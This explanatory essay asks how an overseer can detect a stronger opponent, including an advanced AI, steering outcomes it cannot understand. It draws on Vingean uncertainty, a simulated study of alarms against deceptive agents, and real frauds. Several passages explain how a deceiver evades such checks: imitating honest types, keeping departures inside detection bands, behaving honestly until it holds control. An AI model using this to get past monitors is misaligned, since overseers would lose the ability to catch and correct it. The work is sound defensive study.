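# Detecting that you are being outmaneuvered without understanding the opponent's strategy

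## What an overseer can know about a stronger opponent

A novice playing chess against a strong engine cannot predict the engine's next move, but can predict that they will lose. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the point to the best players alive. Without needing to predict any moves, its writer would bet a lifetime's savings on AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, against all the world's grandmasters conferring over one move a day.

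An overseer supervises a more capable party, such as a fund manager or an advanced AI system, whose reasoning the overseer cannot follow. Here that party is called the opponent, whether or not it is hostile. The overseer wants to know whether the opponent is steering, which means moving outcomes away from what honest behaviour would have produced and toward what the opponent wants. The overseer can compare actual outcomes with the outcomes expected if nobody were steering. The question is how far that comparison can replace understanding what the opponent is doing.

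This question has become pressing for AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on pre-release model tests and concludes that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

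### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

The novice's state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor once rejected a story about a superhuman mind, saying that nobody could write one. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, as an agent gets smarter, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome of those actions.

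Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to explain why an overseer loses confidence about a stronger opponent's actions. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the predicted moves, so IBM's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its play when they built something stronger than themselves. More generally, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its goals. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry correctly objects that a person could work out every move by running Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper, but admits that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle therefore applies to overseers with limited time and computing power, which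 includes all real overseers.

A person can confidently expect to lose to a stronger player without being able to predict its moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player named RandomBlue. At each turn, a person writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The person has the same expectations about the next move from either player, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. People can hold both beliefs because they cannot work through every line of play. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would calculate the result from the move probabilities, so it would expect the same result against both players.

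An unexpected move also means opposite things in the two games. Deep Blue plays whatever it rates highest, so if it makes a move that looked poor, the move is most likely better than it looked, and the person should expect a worse defeat. A poor-looking move from RandomBlue probably is poor. An overseer can therefore learn little from a single surprising action without some prior belief about how competent the opponent is.

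In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov plays better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Someone too weak to tell their play apart would guess the same move for both men in every position. The belief affects only the odds that person gives on the final result. It is still a real belief, because a run of defeats for Kasparov would count against it.

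### Why the opponent's goal matters

*Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example. A local friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport. The visitor cannot guess any of the turns but still knows where the car will end up. Yudkowsky explains that the visitor can predict this because they know that the friend wants them to catch the flight and can plan a route. In chess, everyone likewise knows the opponent's goal because the rules define winning.

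If the friend is replaced by a taxi driver who may be padding the fare, the passenger can be just as sure that the driver will get what he wants, but can no longer predict from this how long the ride will take or what it will cost. Each turn still looks reasonable. Under Vingean uncertainty, confidence that a stronger agent will get its way helps an overseer only if the overseer knows what the agent wants or what honest results would look like. A passenger who knows that the ride normally takes 25 minutes can notice that this driver's rides keep taking 40, even without knowing the streets.

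Perhaps the overseer can infer the opponent's goal from the results. Arbital suggests that if the past consequences of an agent's actions have a compact description, that description is a candidate for the goal and can help predict what will happen next. A comment under *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar argument about thermostats. The heating goes on and off at times nobody can predict, but the room stays at 20°C. A result that holds steady while the actions vary is a sign of control, even when nobody can see how the controller works. This is probably the best general argument for outcome-level detection, though the method works only for variables that somebody thinks to watch.

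Inferring a goal also uses up evidence, as Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) explains. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so improbability alone is not evidence that a mind produced it. The sequence is evidence of a mind only if someone can say which sequences that mind would have preferred. An overseer who does not know this has to use some of the data to establish that there is an optimizer, some to infer its target and some to estimate its strength. Only the remaining data can test the resulting theory, because checking a guessed goal against the same results that suggested it is not a test.

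### Strategies the overseer cannot imagine

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when an observer cannot grasp the full range of its possible strategies, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a chess engine is uncontainable only within the game, since the novice knows that the engine will not, for example, tip over the table.

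In the strong form, the agent relies on facts that the observer lacks. An 11th-century householder could see the point of cooling a house with river water but would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner. An overseer in that position gains little from seeing the opponent's plan in advance, because the overseer can't tell a winning plan from a useless one.

However, unpredictability does not prove superiority. Yudkowsky notes that an AI might surprise people by searching a part of a rich domain that they find awkward, while being less competent than they are. Greater ability gives no advantage in a very small domain such as tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. This holds as long as the players can act only within the game. A machine that could turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its human opponent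 would have options beyond the nine squares.

The Go match of March 2016 between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol showed how hard it can be to tell who is winning. Professionals who studied the first two games thought that Lee had stood well and that AlphaGo took the lead late. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking all along. AlphaGo played to maximize its probability of winning, even if only by half a point, so it had no reason to build the visible lead in territory by which people judge who is ahead. Yudkowsky added a warning to the piece, because AlphaGo then lost the fourth game with some strange play, and the even-looking boards may have been a quirk of its search method. Either way, territory was a poor guide to who was winning, and an overseer needs to track results that the opponent has to change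 in order to benefit.

### Kinds of evidence

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Sorting that evidence by source is useful when overseeing, for example, an AI that manages the budget of a city's roads department, choosing suppliers and approving invoices.

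- Outcome-level evidence comes from results alone. The department pays 9% more per kilometre of new road surface than similar departments do, year after year.
- Behaviour-level evidence comes from what the AI visibly does or says. It splits a large order in two, and each half falls just under the sum that requires a human signature.
- Internal evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer, without any account of what they mean. The activations for one supplier's invoices look unlike those for all the others.

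Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of how and why the AI's computation produces the result. An analyst with this knowledge could show, for instance, that the model has learned which invoices the auditors tend to sample and approves inflated prices on the rest. Internal anomaly detection also uses data from inside the model, but it provides much less understanding because it flags unusual activations that nobody can interpret.

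An opponent can disguise some of this evidence more easily than the rest. It chooses its visible actions, and a strongly uncontainable opponent can make them look innocent. Results are harder to disguise, because an opponent that wants the city's money has to take it from somewhere. But results arrive slowly and are very noisy, and in this example the AI keeps the accounts that would show the loss.

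### The vocabulary of a test, with a coin

Suppose the opponent tosses a coin 100 times, and the overseer pays a dollar for each head and collects a dollar for each tail. The coin lands heads 60 times. The baseline is the distribution of outcomes we would expect if nobody were steering them. For a fair coin, the baseline has a mean of 50 heads and a standard deviation of 5. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and the baseline's mean, here (60 − 50)/5 = 2.

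The overseer raises the alarm if 100 tosses produce 60 or more heads. A fair coin does this about 2.8% of the time. This is the false alarm rate, the chance that the test flags an honest opponent. Detection power is the chance that the test flags a steering opponent within a given amount of data. It is about 54% against a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but only about 7% against one that lands heads 52% of the time, so slight steering is hard to catch. With 1,000 tosses and the alarm set at 531 or more heads, the false alarm rate stays just under 3%, and the chance of catching the 52% coin rises only to about a quarter.

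*Measuring Optimization Power* expresses the same kind of surprise in bits. It takes the probability that an unsteered process would do at least as well by the opponent's preferences, and counts how many times a probability of 1 must be halved to reach it. Getting 60 or more heads in 100 fair coin flips comes to about 5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline explicit as a "default distribution", which can represent what an observer expects to happen if the agent does not act.

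A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* fairly objects that the overseer must consider how probable a result would be under steering, as well as how improbable it is under honest play. If any optimizer in the area would have produced at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there is none. In the coin game, if the opponent's only possible trick is a two-headed coin, 60 heads out of 100 clears the opponent, even though the z-score is 2. The overseer can also miss real cheating. If the stakes vary from toss to toss, a cheat can make the heads fall on the high-stakes tosses and still finish with exactly 50 heads and a z-score of zero. So the overseer doesn't need to know the opponent's method, but does need some idea of what the opponent stands to gain.

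### Rival answers

One argument for relying on outcomes is that they are what the overseer cares about. An opponent that steers events has to shift some result in its own favour, whatever its method, and if no result that matters ever shifts, there is no harm to detect. Checking outcomes also does not require examining the opponent's strategy, so a cleverer strategy does not by itself make the check harder to run. A player can raise an alarm when events and payoffs stop fitting its model of the opponent, even if that model is too limited to explain the deception.

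Those who think an overseer must understand the opponent's mechanism reply that results can come too late. An opponent can behave honestly for as long as it needs to. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would make none until it controlled all the matter around it. Until then, an overseer counting paperclips would see nothing wrong. Vinge's Principle does not rule out understanding the mechanism. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched through positions and knew from this that it was trying to win. Such abstract knowledge would be very useful to an overseer. But people wrote Deep Blue's search procedure, whereas a large neural network acquires its procedures in training, and nobody has a description of them.

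On the most pessimistic view, no detector is good enough, and the overseer has to change the situation instead by limiting what the opponent can touch, removing its reasons to steer, or refusing to use systems that nobody can check. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, comes close to this view in arguing that advances in AI capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize the systems. One reason for the pessimism appears in the explainer *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, which says that people facing a misaligned superintelligence could predict that it would succeed, but not what it would do. Similarly, an overseer can learn from an alarm based on results that something is going wrong, but not which action to block. Tic-tac-toe suggests that changing the situation can work, because on a small enough board the stronger player has no useful advantage. But such restrictions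 also make the system less useful. If the roads department let its AI make only decisions that a clerk could check exhaustively, the AI would save the clerk very little work.

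## A worked model: a player that detects deception it cannot explain

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) programmed a simple player to recognize when a cleverer one was deceiving it, even though it could not work out how, and measured how much this helped. IPOMDP is short for "interactive partially observable Markov decision process", a standard mathematical framework for agents that plan while forming beliefs about one another. The Hebrew letter aleph stands for the opponents that a player has no model of. All the players are computer programs, so the researchers know exactly what the weaker one can understand.

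### Depth of mentalising

Depth of mentalising (DoM) measures how many layers of "he thinks that I think" a player can handle. The scale starts at −1.

- A DoM(−1) player has no model of other players and reacts to their moves as it would to the weather.
- A DoM(0) player assumes that everyone else is DoM(−1) and tries to infer from their moves what they want.
- A DoM(1) player assumes that its opponent is DoM(0). It can simulate that opponent's beliefs and plan how to change them.

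Each player assumes that its opponent is one level shallower than itself, and it cannot model a deeper one. A complete model of a DoM(1) player includes that player's model of the DoM(0) player. If the DoM(0) player tried to build this model, it would have to put a complete copy of itself inside, and that copy would need another copy, without end. According to Alon and colleagues, every framework of nested beliefs has this limit. The handicap is worse than the chess novice's, because a novice with unlimited time could trace Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but the possibilities a DoM(0) player considers do not include the deeper opponent.

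AI systems can already model how their opponents respond to them. In the poker games in *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents with memory built models of their opponents, and some reasoned about how an opponent had adapted to their betting. These agents departed from textbook play to exploit apparent weaknesses.

### How the deeper sender cheats

The main test is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

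The receiver is DoM(0) and knows of three types of sender, all DoM(−1). A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. The other two are self-interested and differ only in the minimum they want to keep, 0.1 of each unit for one and 0.5 for the other. Both open with an offer near zero and raise it when the receiver refuses.

The receiver has a good strategy against all of them. It turns down a self-interested sender's offers until the sender will not raise them any further. A random sender's next offer does not depend on the receiver's last answer, so the receiver gains nothing by refusing and accepts every offer.

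The deceptive sender is also self-interested, but it is DoM(1) and can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer. A simple self-interested sender would almost never do that, so the receiver concludes that it is facing a random sender. The deceptive sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, a deceptive sender with a minimum of 0.1 keeps 40% more than the receiver expects, and one with a minimum of 0.5 keeps 70% more.

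The receiver falls for this because it updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of each type proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance that this type would make the offers seen so far. A random sender has the same chance of producing any particular sequence of 12 offers, (1/11)¹², so twelve offers of 0.1 are as probable under the random type as any varied sequence.

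Bayes' rule also only ranks the types on the list. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, notes that the resulting probabilities are relative and do not show whether any of the models is correct. A player cannot simply rule out a type that had some chance of producing every action so far, as *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) explains. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, instead treat a model of another agent as a statistical hypothesis. Their program generates actions from the model and tests whether the real actions could have come from it too. If the model keeps failing, the agent can switch to a cautious default strategy. Alon and colleagues give their receiver a similar test and add a check on its earnings.

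### The alarm

Alon and colleagues define the damage from deception as the victim's regret, the gap between what it earned and what a player that reasons deeply enough to see through the bluff would have earned. The victim cannot calculate this gap, but it can compare its earnings with what it expected to earn from the sender it thought it was facing, without any theory of the deception. The alarm combines this reward check with a typicality check on the pattern of offers.

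The receiver uses the typicality check to judge whether a given type of sender would plausibly produce this sequence of offers. The simplest version compares frequencies. Suppose a type should make offer *a* with probability F(a), and *a* has made up a fraction F̂(a) of the offers so far. The history is typical if |F̂(a) − F(a)| ≤ δ·F(a) for every possible offer, where δ sets the tolerance. A fixed δ works badly in a short game. With 11 possible offers and δ fixed at 0.1, no sequence of 12 offers could pass, so the researchers let δ vary with the length of the history. The frequency version also assumes that each offer is independent of the last, which is false for a self-interested sender that responds to refusals.

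For the ultimatum game they therefore use gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well and irregular ones compress poorly. In each round, and for each type of sender, the receiver does the following:

1. It simulates 200 sequences of offers that this type might have made so far.
2. It compresses each simulated sequence with gzip and records the compression ratio.
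3. It compresses the real sequence of offers.
4. It counts the real sequence as typical if its ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios.

With δ = 0.1, the ratio must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A sender that repeatedly offers 0.1 produces a sequence too regular to have come from a random sender.

The reward check works the same way, using the receiver's total earnings. The receiver simulates the total it would have earned from each type of sender, and checks whether its actual total falls between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. Suppose ω is 0.1, and a deceptive sender offers 0.5 in the first round and 0.1 in every round after that. After four rounds the receiver has 0.8 units. A random sender would have given it so little only about 3% of the time, so the random type fails the check.

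The check limits what a deceptive sender can take even if the alarm never sounds. Over 12 rounds, a receiver that accepts everything from a random sender earns 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 and a 10th percentile of about 4.6. To pass for random until the end, the deceptive sender must give the receiver roughly 4.6 units, when it could otherwise have given only 1.6.

The receiver permanently removes a type from its list the first time that type fails either check, because the researchers assume that a sender never changes type during a game. The alarm sounds when no types are left.

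Raising δ or ω narrows the band between the percentiles, which makes the alarm more sensitive. (In the frequency version of the typicality check, raising δ has the opposite effect. The paper also twice calls ω "small" when describing a narrow band.) Because each band has an upper and a lower limit, a sender more generous than any known type can also set off the alarm, though the researchers note that a receiver could ignore surprises in its favour.

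### A threat that costs both sides

When the alarm sounds, the receiver learns only that the sender is none of the types it knows. It can no longer predict the sender and has to assume that the sender can predict it. Alon and colleagues therefore give the receiver a fixed response that does not depend on its beliefs about the sender.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the player responds with minimax play, choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In the ultimatum game, a mixed-motive game in which both players can gain from a deal, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The idea builds on *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018), which models irritation in people playing a repeated game of trust. In that model, a sufficiently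 irritated player stops cooperating.

Ordinarily an opponent might doubt such a threat, because a receiver that turns down 0.1 gives up money to punish someone. Here the refusal is automatic, and the deceptive sender knows this because it can simulate the receiver, including its alarm. It can foresee losing every remaining round, so it has a reason to offer more. The threat could not deter a shallower cheat, which would not foresee the refusal. But the same foresight lets the deeper sender work out how little it can offer without setting off the alarm. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, an earlier version of the paper, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) concede that the defence gives deeper players one more thing to manipulate, but argue that it still leaves them less room to exploit the victim.

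Permanent refusal is a crude penalty. An honest sender may make a few odd offers by chance, and punishing it for the rest of the game serves no purpose. The researchers suggest that a warning would be enough if the players could communicate.

### What the simulations found

In the paper's main illustration, with δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the alarm reduces the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceptive sender still poses as random, but it has to vary its offers and make some higher ones. Eventually the receiver's total falls below the band, and the reward check ends the game. With δ raised to 0.3, the sender with the lower minimum trips the typicality check after six rounds, and the ratio is still lower than without an alarm.

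A lower ratio does not necessarily mean that the receiver is better off, since refusal leaves both players with nothing. The 2024 version calls the outcome "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)". Without the alarm, a deceived receiver earns about 0.1 per round. The researchers tried 25 combinations of δ and ω. Against the sender that tries to keep at least 0.1, most combinations increased the receiver's reward and the best doubled it, but some cut it by more than half.

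Against the sender that wants to keep at least 0.5, the receiver earned more than 0.1 only when both parameters were at 0.1. The width of the reward band partly explains this. To stay inside it for 12 rounds with ω at 0.1, a sender has to offer about 0.38 on average, which leaves this sender 0.12 per round above its minimum. With ω at 0.3, that surplus shrinks to about 0.05. The disguise is then hardly worth keeping up, so the sender soon provokes the refusal. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence because the sender gains far less from cheating, but the refusal also reduces the receiver's earnings.

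The reward check usually fires before the typicality check. This fits the idea that results are harder to disguise than actions, since a sender can shuffle its offers without losing anything but has to give up some of its own earnings to raise their total. But the order depends on the settings, and the typicality check is more likely to fire first when the reward band is wide (ω at 0.1 or 0.2). It also tends to catch senders in the early rounds, before a shortfall in earnings has built up.

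The alarm's greatest weakness is how often it goes off against honest senders. Even with both parameters at 0.1, the loosest setting in the tests, the probability of a false alarm against a truly random sender is only somewhat below one half, and at strict settings it is close to one. False alarms are this common because, with ω at 0.1, the reward check alone rejects about a fifth of honest totals each round, and the receiver repeats the check every round and never disregards a failure. Alon and colleagues accept that the mechanism is "overly aggressive". A wider band would reduce the false alarms but let more deception through.

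These false alarms reduce the receiver's earnings. Against an honest random sender it should earn 0.5 per round, but with the alarm at its loosest it earns about 0.4. That is a loss of at least 0.1 per round, while the gain against the easier of the two deceivers is at most about 0.1, so the alarm increases the receiver's earnings only if deceivers are at least as common as random senders. It might still be worth having if a successful deceiver could do much greater harm than it can in this game.

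No combination of δ and ω works best against all the senders. The receiver can tune the alarm against simulated honest senders to reduce false alarms, but it has no model of the deceiver, so it cannot tell in advance how much deception a given setting will miss.

### The zero-sum version

The paper's appendix describes a zero-sum game in which chance picks one of two payoff tables. One player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player may know which table is in force, but the column player never does, and neither sees any payoffs until all 12 rounds are over. A DoM(0) column player watches the row player's moves, infers the table and picks the column where it loses nothing. A DoM(1) row player exploits this by opening with a misleading move, so the column player chooses a column that loses it 4 units. A DoM(2) column player recognizes the bluff and wins 2 units a round. The row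 player is now the one being exploited, but without an alarm it attributes the column player's strange choices to random error.

With the alarm, the row player notices that these choices do not fit any DoM(0) player. It has to rely on the typicality check, because the hidden payoffs make the reward check impossible. It then switches to minimax play, which in this game is the same as playing honestly. The DoM(2) player can then do no better than hold it to zero, so neither side gains or loses. This defense leaves the victim better off, which makes it much more attractive than refusal in the ultimatum game, where the victim has to hurt itself to hurt the sender.

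### What the model takes for granted

The receiver starts with a complete list of the honest types, and the researchers assume that its model can lack only depth, so any mismatch must come from a player of unexpected depth. In practice, an honest opponent may have preferences that are missing from the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that after a surprising move, a player must decide whether it was an isolated mistake or a sign of how the other will behave in future. The aleph receiver never considers that a surprising move might be a mistake. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that such a player could come to treat harmless behaviour as hostile, and suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia in people.

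A deceiver can disguise itself as one of the honest types on the victim's list. The trick in the ultimatum game works because the receiver believes that some senders act at random, and accepts any offer from them. The researchers expect deception whenever the list includes a type that the victim treats more favourably than it would treat the deceiver. So if an overseer tolerates erratic behaviour from honest systems, a dishonest one can imitate it. Erratic behaviour also makes the alarm less accurate, because it widens the range of results that an honest opponent might produce.

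In the ultimatum game, the receiver also knows the payoffs, sees its earnings after every round and plays the same partner 12 times. In the zero-sum game, hiding the payoffs was enough to disable the reward check. The roads department whose AI keeps the accounts could be in a similar position.

The approach assumes that a deceiver must at some point depart from the type its victim believes it to be in order to gain. If it never does, the victim's strategy is already the best reply to its behaviour. The argument is good in the ultimatum game, where a perfect imitation of a random sender pays the receiver 0.5 per round and does no harm. But Alon and colleagues admit that their mechanism cannot detect a perfect imitator, or one whose departures are small enough. They also mention the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, who is generous until the children are in her power. Against an opponent that needs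 only one dishonest move, the departure may come too late for any check on past rounds to help.

*AVCORP* (2026), a corpus for training deception detectors, instead assumes that a detector has to work out what the other player wants it to believe, and why. The aleph receiver can raise an alarm without doing this, but it cannot distinguish a deceiver from an honest stranger. Its many false alarms suggest that some understanding of the opponent's intentions would help, even if detection is possible without it.

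Alon and colleagues propose using a similar mechanism to detect manipulation by language models, which would compare a model's output with what one would expect in that context. They have not tested this. The receiver in their game can simulate 200 honest histories every round because it has an exact description of each honest type. For a random sender, that description is a list of 11 equal probabilities. Somebody would first have to establish what honest behaviour looks like for a language model in open-ended use.

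## Establishing what honest outcomes would look like

The receiver in the ultimatum game had an exact description of every honest sender. A real overseer has to find a baseline elsewhere, usually in the known odds of a game, the results of comparable parties, or the opponent's own past record. Sometimes the overseer can also experiment by doing without the opponent's help in some cases. Investigators have used several of these baselines to expose frauds before anyone knew how the frauds worked, which provides some evidence of how good the baselines are.

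### Known odds

In Texas hold 'em poker, each player has two hidden cards, and much of the skill lies in guessing what the others hold. In August 2007 Todd Witteles, a professional, lost $15,000 on the website Absolute Poker playing against a newcomer called Greycat, who made big bets on weak hands. He recalled in CBS News' *How Online Gamblers Unmasked Cheaters* (2008) that Greycat's style was sure to lose, yet Greycat won day after day.

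A few weeks later an account called Potripper won $428,520 in a tournament on the same site. According to HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, Potripper won all 20 hands against the other finalist. A player with a 60% chance of winning each hand would do this about once in 27,000 attempts. The streak is suspicious but not conclusive, because a large site runs so many games that some honest player will eventually have one like it.

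The company told people who complained that its investigation had found no breach. It also said that nobody could possibly see another player's hole cards, Card Player reported. Then one of its staff mistakenly sent the losing finalist a 65,000-line spreadsheet that included the cards of Potripper's opponents in thousands of games. Michael Josem, a computer security expert, used it to calculate that the cheater's win rate was about 15 standard deviations above the mean. He told CBS News that this was like winning a one-in-a-million jackpot six times in a row. On a normal curve it is far less likely than that, but neither figure should be taken literally, because real win rates may not follow a normal curve so far from the mean.

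Known odds give a complete baseline only in games of pure chance. In poker, the odds of the deal are known exactly, but nobody has a formula for how often an honest expert should win. Josem therefore compared the suspect with the site's other players, most of whom had won or lost a little.

The players also had evidence from how the cheater played. Serge Ravitch, a lawyer turned professional player, reviewed thousands of old hands and noticed that a suspect account bet everything when its opponent was bluffing and folded when the opponent had a good hand. That suggested what kind of cheating was going on, but not how anyone had managed it. The spreadsheet also contained an internet address, which the players traced to an employee. The company then admitted the breach and refunded $1.6 million.

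Players at a sister site, UltimateBet, suspected an account called NioNio, which had won $300,000 in a brief stretch while rarely losing. The company's timeline, in Card Player's *Owner of UltimateBet Confirms Security Breach* (2008), says players became suspicious in January 2008. In February a preliminary analysis found abnormally high winning statistics, and these results led investigators to hidden code in an old auditing system that revealed the hole cards.

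According to the regulator's final decision, described in Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*, the cheating lasted from June 2003 to December 2007 and involved 23 accounts using 117 usernames. The company repaid more than $22 million. Its officials admitted to the Post that the winning statistics should have prompted an investigation, but the previous owners had made the cheaters VIP players, whose accounts received less scrutiny.

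A bookmaker has an even better baseline, because its odds imply a probability for every bet, but the baseline helps only if someone compares the results with it. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, fined the betting company FanDuel $350,000 for failing to act on warning signs that included a near-perfect win rate. According to the law firm Cassels, FanDuel accepted 144 suspicious bets on Czech table tennis from three accounts in October and November 2024.

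### Comparable parties

When the odds aren't known, the overseer can look at others doing the same job. The best-known example is the case against Bernard Madoff, a prominent Wall Street broker who ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. Around the start of 2000, an investment firm asked its employee Harry Markopolos to copy Madoff's strategy. Madoff claimed to buy 30 to 35 large American stocks, sell options that capped his gains and use others to limit his losses. A fund that did this would rise and fall with the market, but less sharply.

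Madoff's reported returns did not fit this pattern. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), Markopolos told Congress that Madoff had reported losses in 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had 28 losing months (26 in his earlier submission to the regulator). If Madoff had faced the market's chance of a loss each month, and the months were independent, the probability of three or fewer losing months would have been about 1 in 40 billion. The correlation between his returns and the index was 6%. Markopolos expected about 50% and would have accepted 30% to 60%.

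He also compared Madoff with Gateway, a publicly traded fund that used a similar strategy. The annual returns below come from his submission, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American investment regulator, later released as *Requested Files* (2001).

| Return (%) | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | 14.6 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
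| Gateway | 7.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| S&P 500 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 37.6 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 28.6 | 21.0 |

Madoff's returns were much more remarkable for their steadiness than for their size. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001) looked at Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff, and found that its raw return over five years ranked only 240th out of 423 funds. But it ranked first among the 41 funds with equally long records on the Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's return above the risk-free interest rate by the standard deviation of its returns.

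After the collapse, Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, simulated the advertised strategy on market data from December 1990 to October 2008. Their basic version earned 11.7% a year, slightly more than Fairfield Sentry's 10.6%. But its standard deviation was 10.7%, compared with Fairfield Sentry's 2.45%, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.66, compared with 2.47. With more realistic option prices, the strategy earned about five percentage points less. An overseer who checked only the average return could easily have missed the fraud, so the choice of statistic for the baseline matters.

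The choice of comparison group also matters. Markopolos had a precise baseline because Madoff had said what strategy he was using. Comparing Madoff's fund with hedge funds in general, which follow many different strategies, gave weaker evidence. RiskData (2009), a risk-software vendor, screened 1,952 funds by Sharpe ratio and flagged 78. Six of these were Madoff's fund or others that fed it, so about one flagged fund in 13 was tied to an identified fraud. The firm's own preferred measure flagged only 20 funds, including the same six, but RiskData ran the comparison already knowing which funds it wanted to find.

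### Why the warnings about Madoff led nowhere

Markopolos says he needed less than four hours to prove that Madoff was a fraud, but he could not tell what kind. The returns might have been fictitious, or they might have been real profits from front-running, in which a broker illegally trades ahead of its customers' orders. He took his findings to the SEC in May 2000 and sent further versions in 2001 and 2005.

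According to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general, the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and carried out two investigations and three examinations. The examinations of 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running. Staff repeatedly caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations, and they never verified his trades through an independent third party. They came close when a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for clearing his trades replied that his account had shown no activity in the period in question, but nobody followed up.

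SEC examiner Lamore (2005) explained his doubts about Markopolos in an e-mail, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, writing that Markopolos "doesn't have the detailed understanding of Madoffs operations that we do". The examiners thought they understood those operations, but much of their understanding came from Madoff, and it led them to dismiss sound evidence from results. This is a serious problem for the view that an overseer should trust only an understanding of the mechanism.

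The failed examinations also made things worse. Kotz found that Madoff cited them to hesitant investors, who were reassured by them. Markopolos told the U.S. House of Representatives that the scheme grew from under $7 billion in 2000 to $50 billion. In fairness to the SEC, it said it received thousands of tips a year, and Markopolos worked for a competing firm and had asked about a reward. But a request to the right third party would have settled the matter with little effort.

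### Past records and retests

An opponent's own record is often the easiest baseline to obtain. Chess ratings, for example, predict a player's future scores from past ones. But people sometimes improve honestly, and an overseer does not want to punish a good teacher for an unusually good year.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, faced this problem in the Chicago public schools, where some teachers or administrators were altering pupils' answer sheets to raise scores. Their account in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* describes two signs that their algorithm looked for in each classroom:

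- Unexpected swings in test scores. Altered answers raise a class's score without teaching it anything, so the gain tends to vanish when the pupils next take a test honestly.
- Unusual patterns of answers within the class. If a teacher corrects the same run of questions on many sheets, those sheets will share an improbable string of answers.

Either sign can have an innocent cause. A class may have a gifted teacher one year and a poor one the next, and pupils who learned the same material may make the same mistakes. An honest class is much less likely to show both signs strongly. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. A later summary, NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, gives 3–5%.

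Chicago's school system then let them check their predictions by retesting over 100 classrooms in spring 2002. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), also by Jacob and Levitt, reports the results. Scores fell sharply in classes that the algorithm had marked as likely cheaters. Randomly selected classes kept their gains, as did classes that had improved a great deal but that the algorithm had classified as honest.

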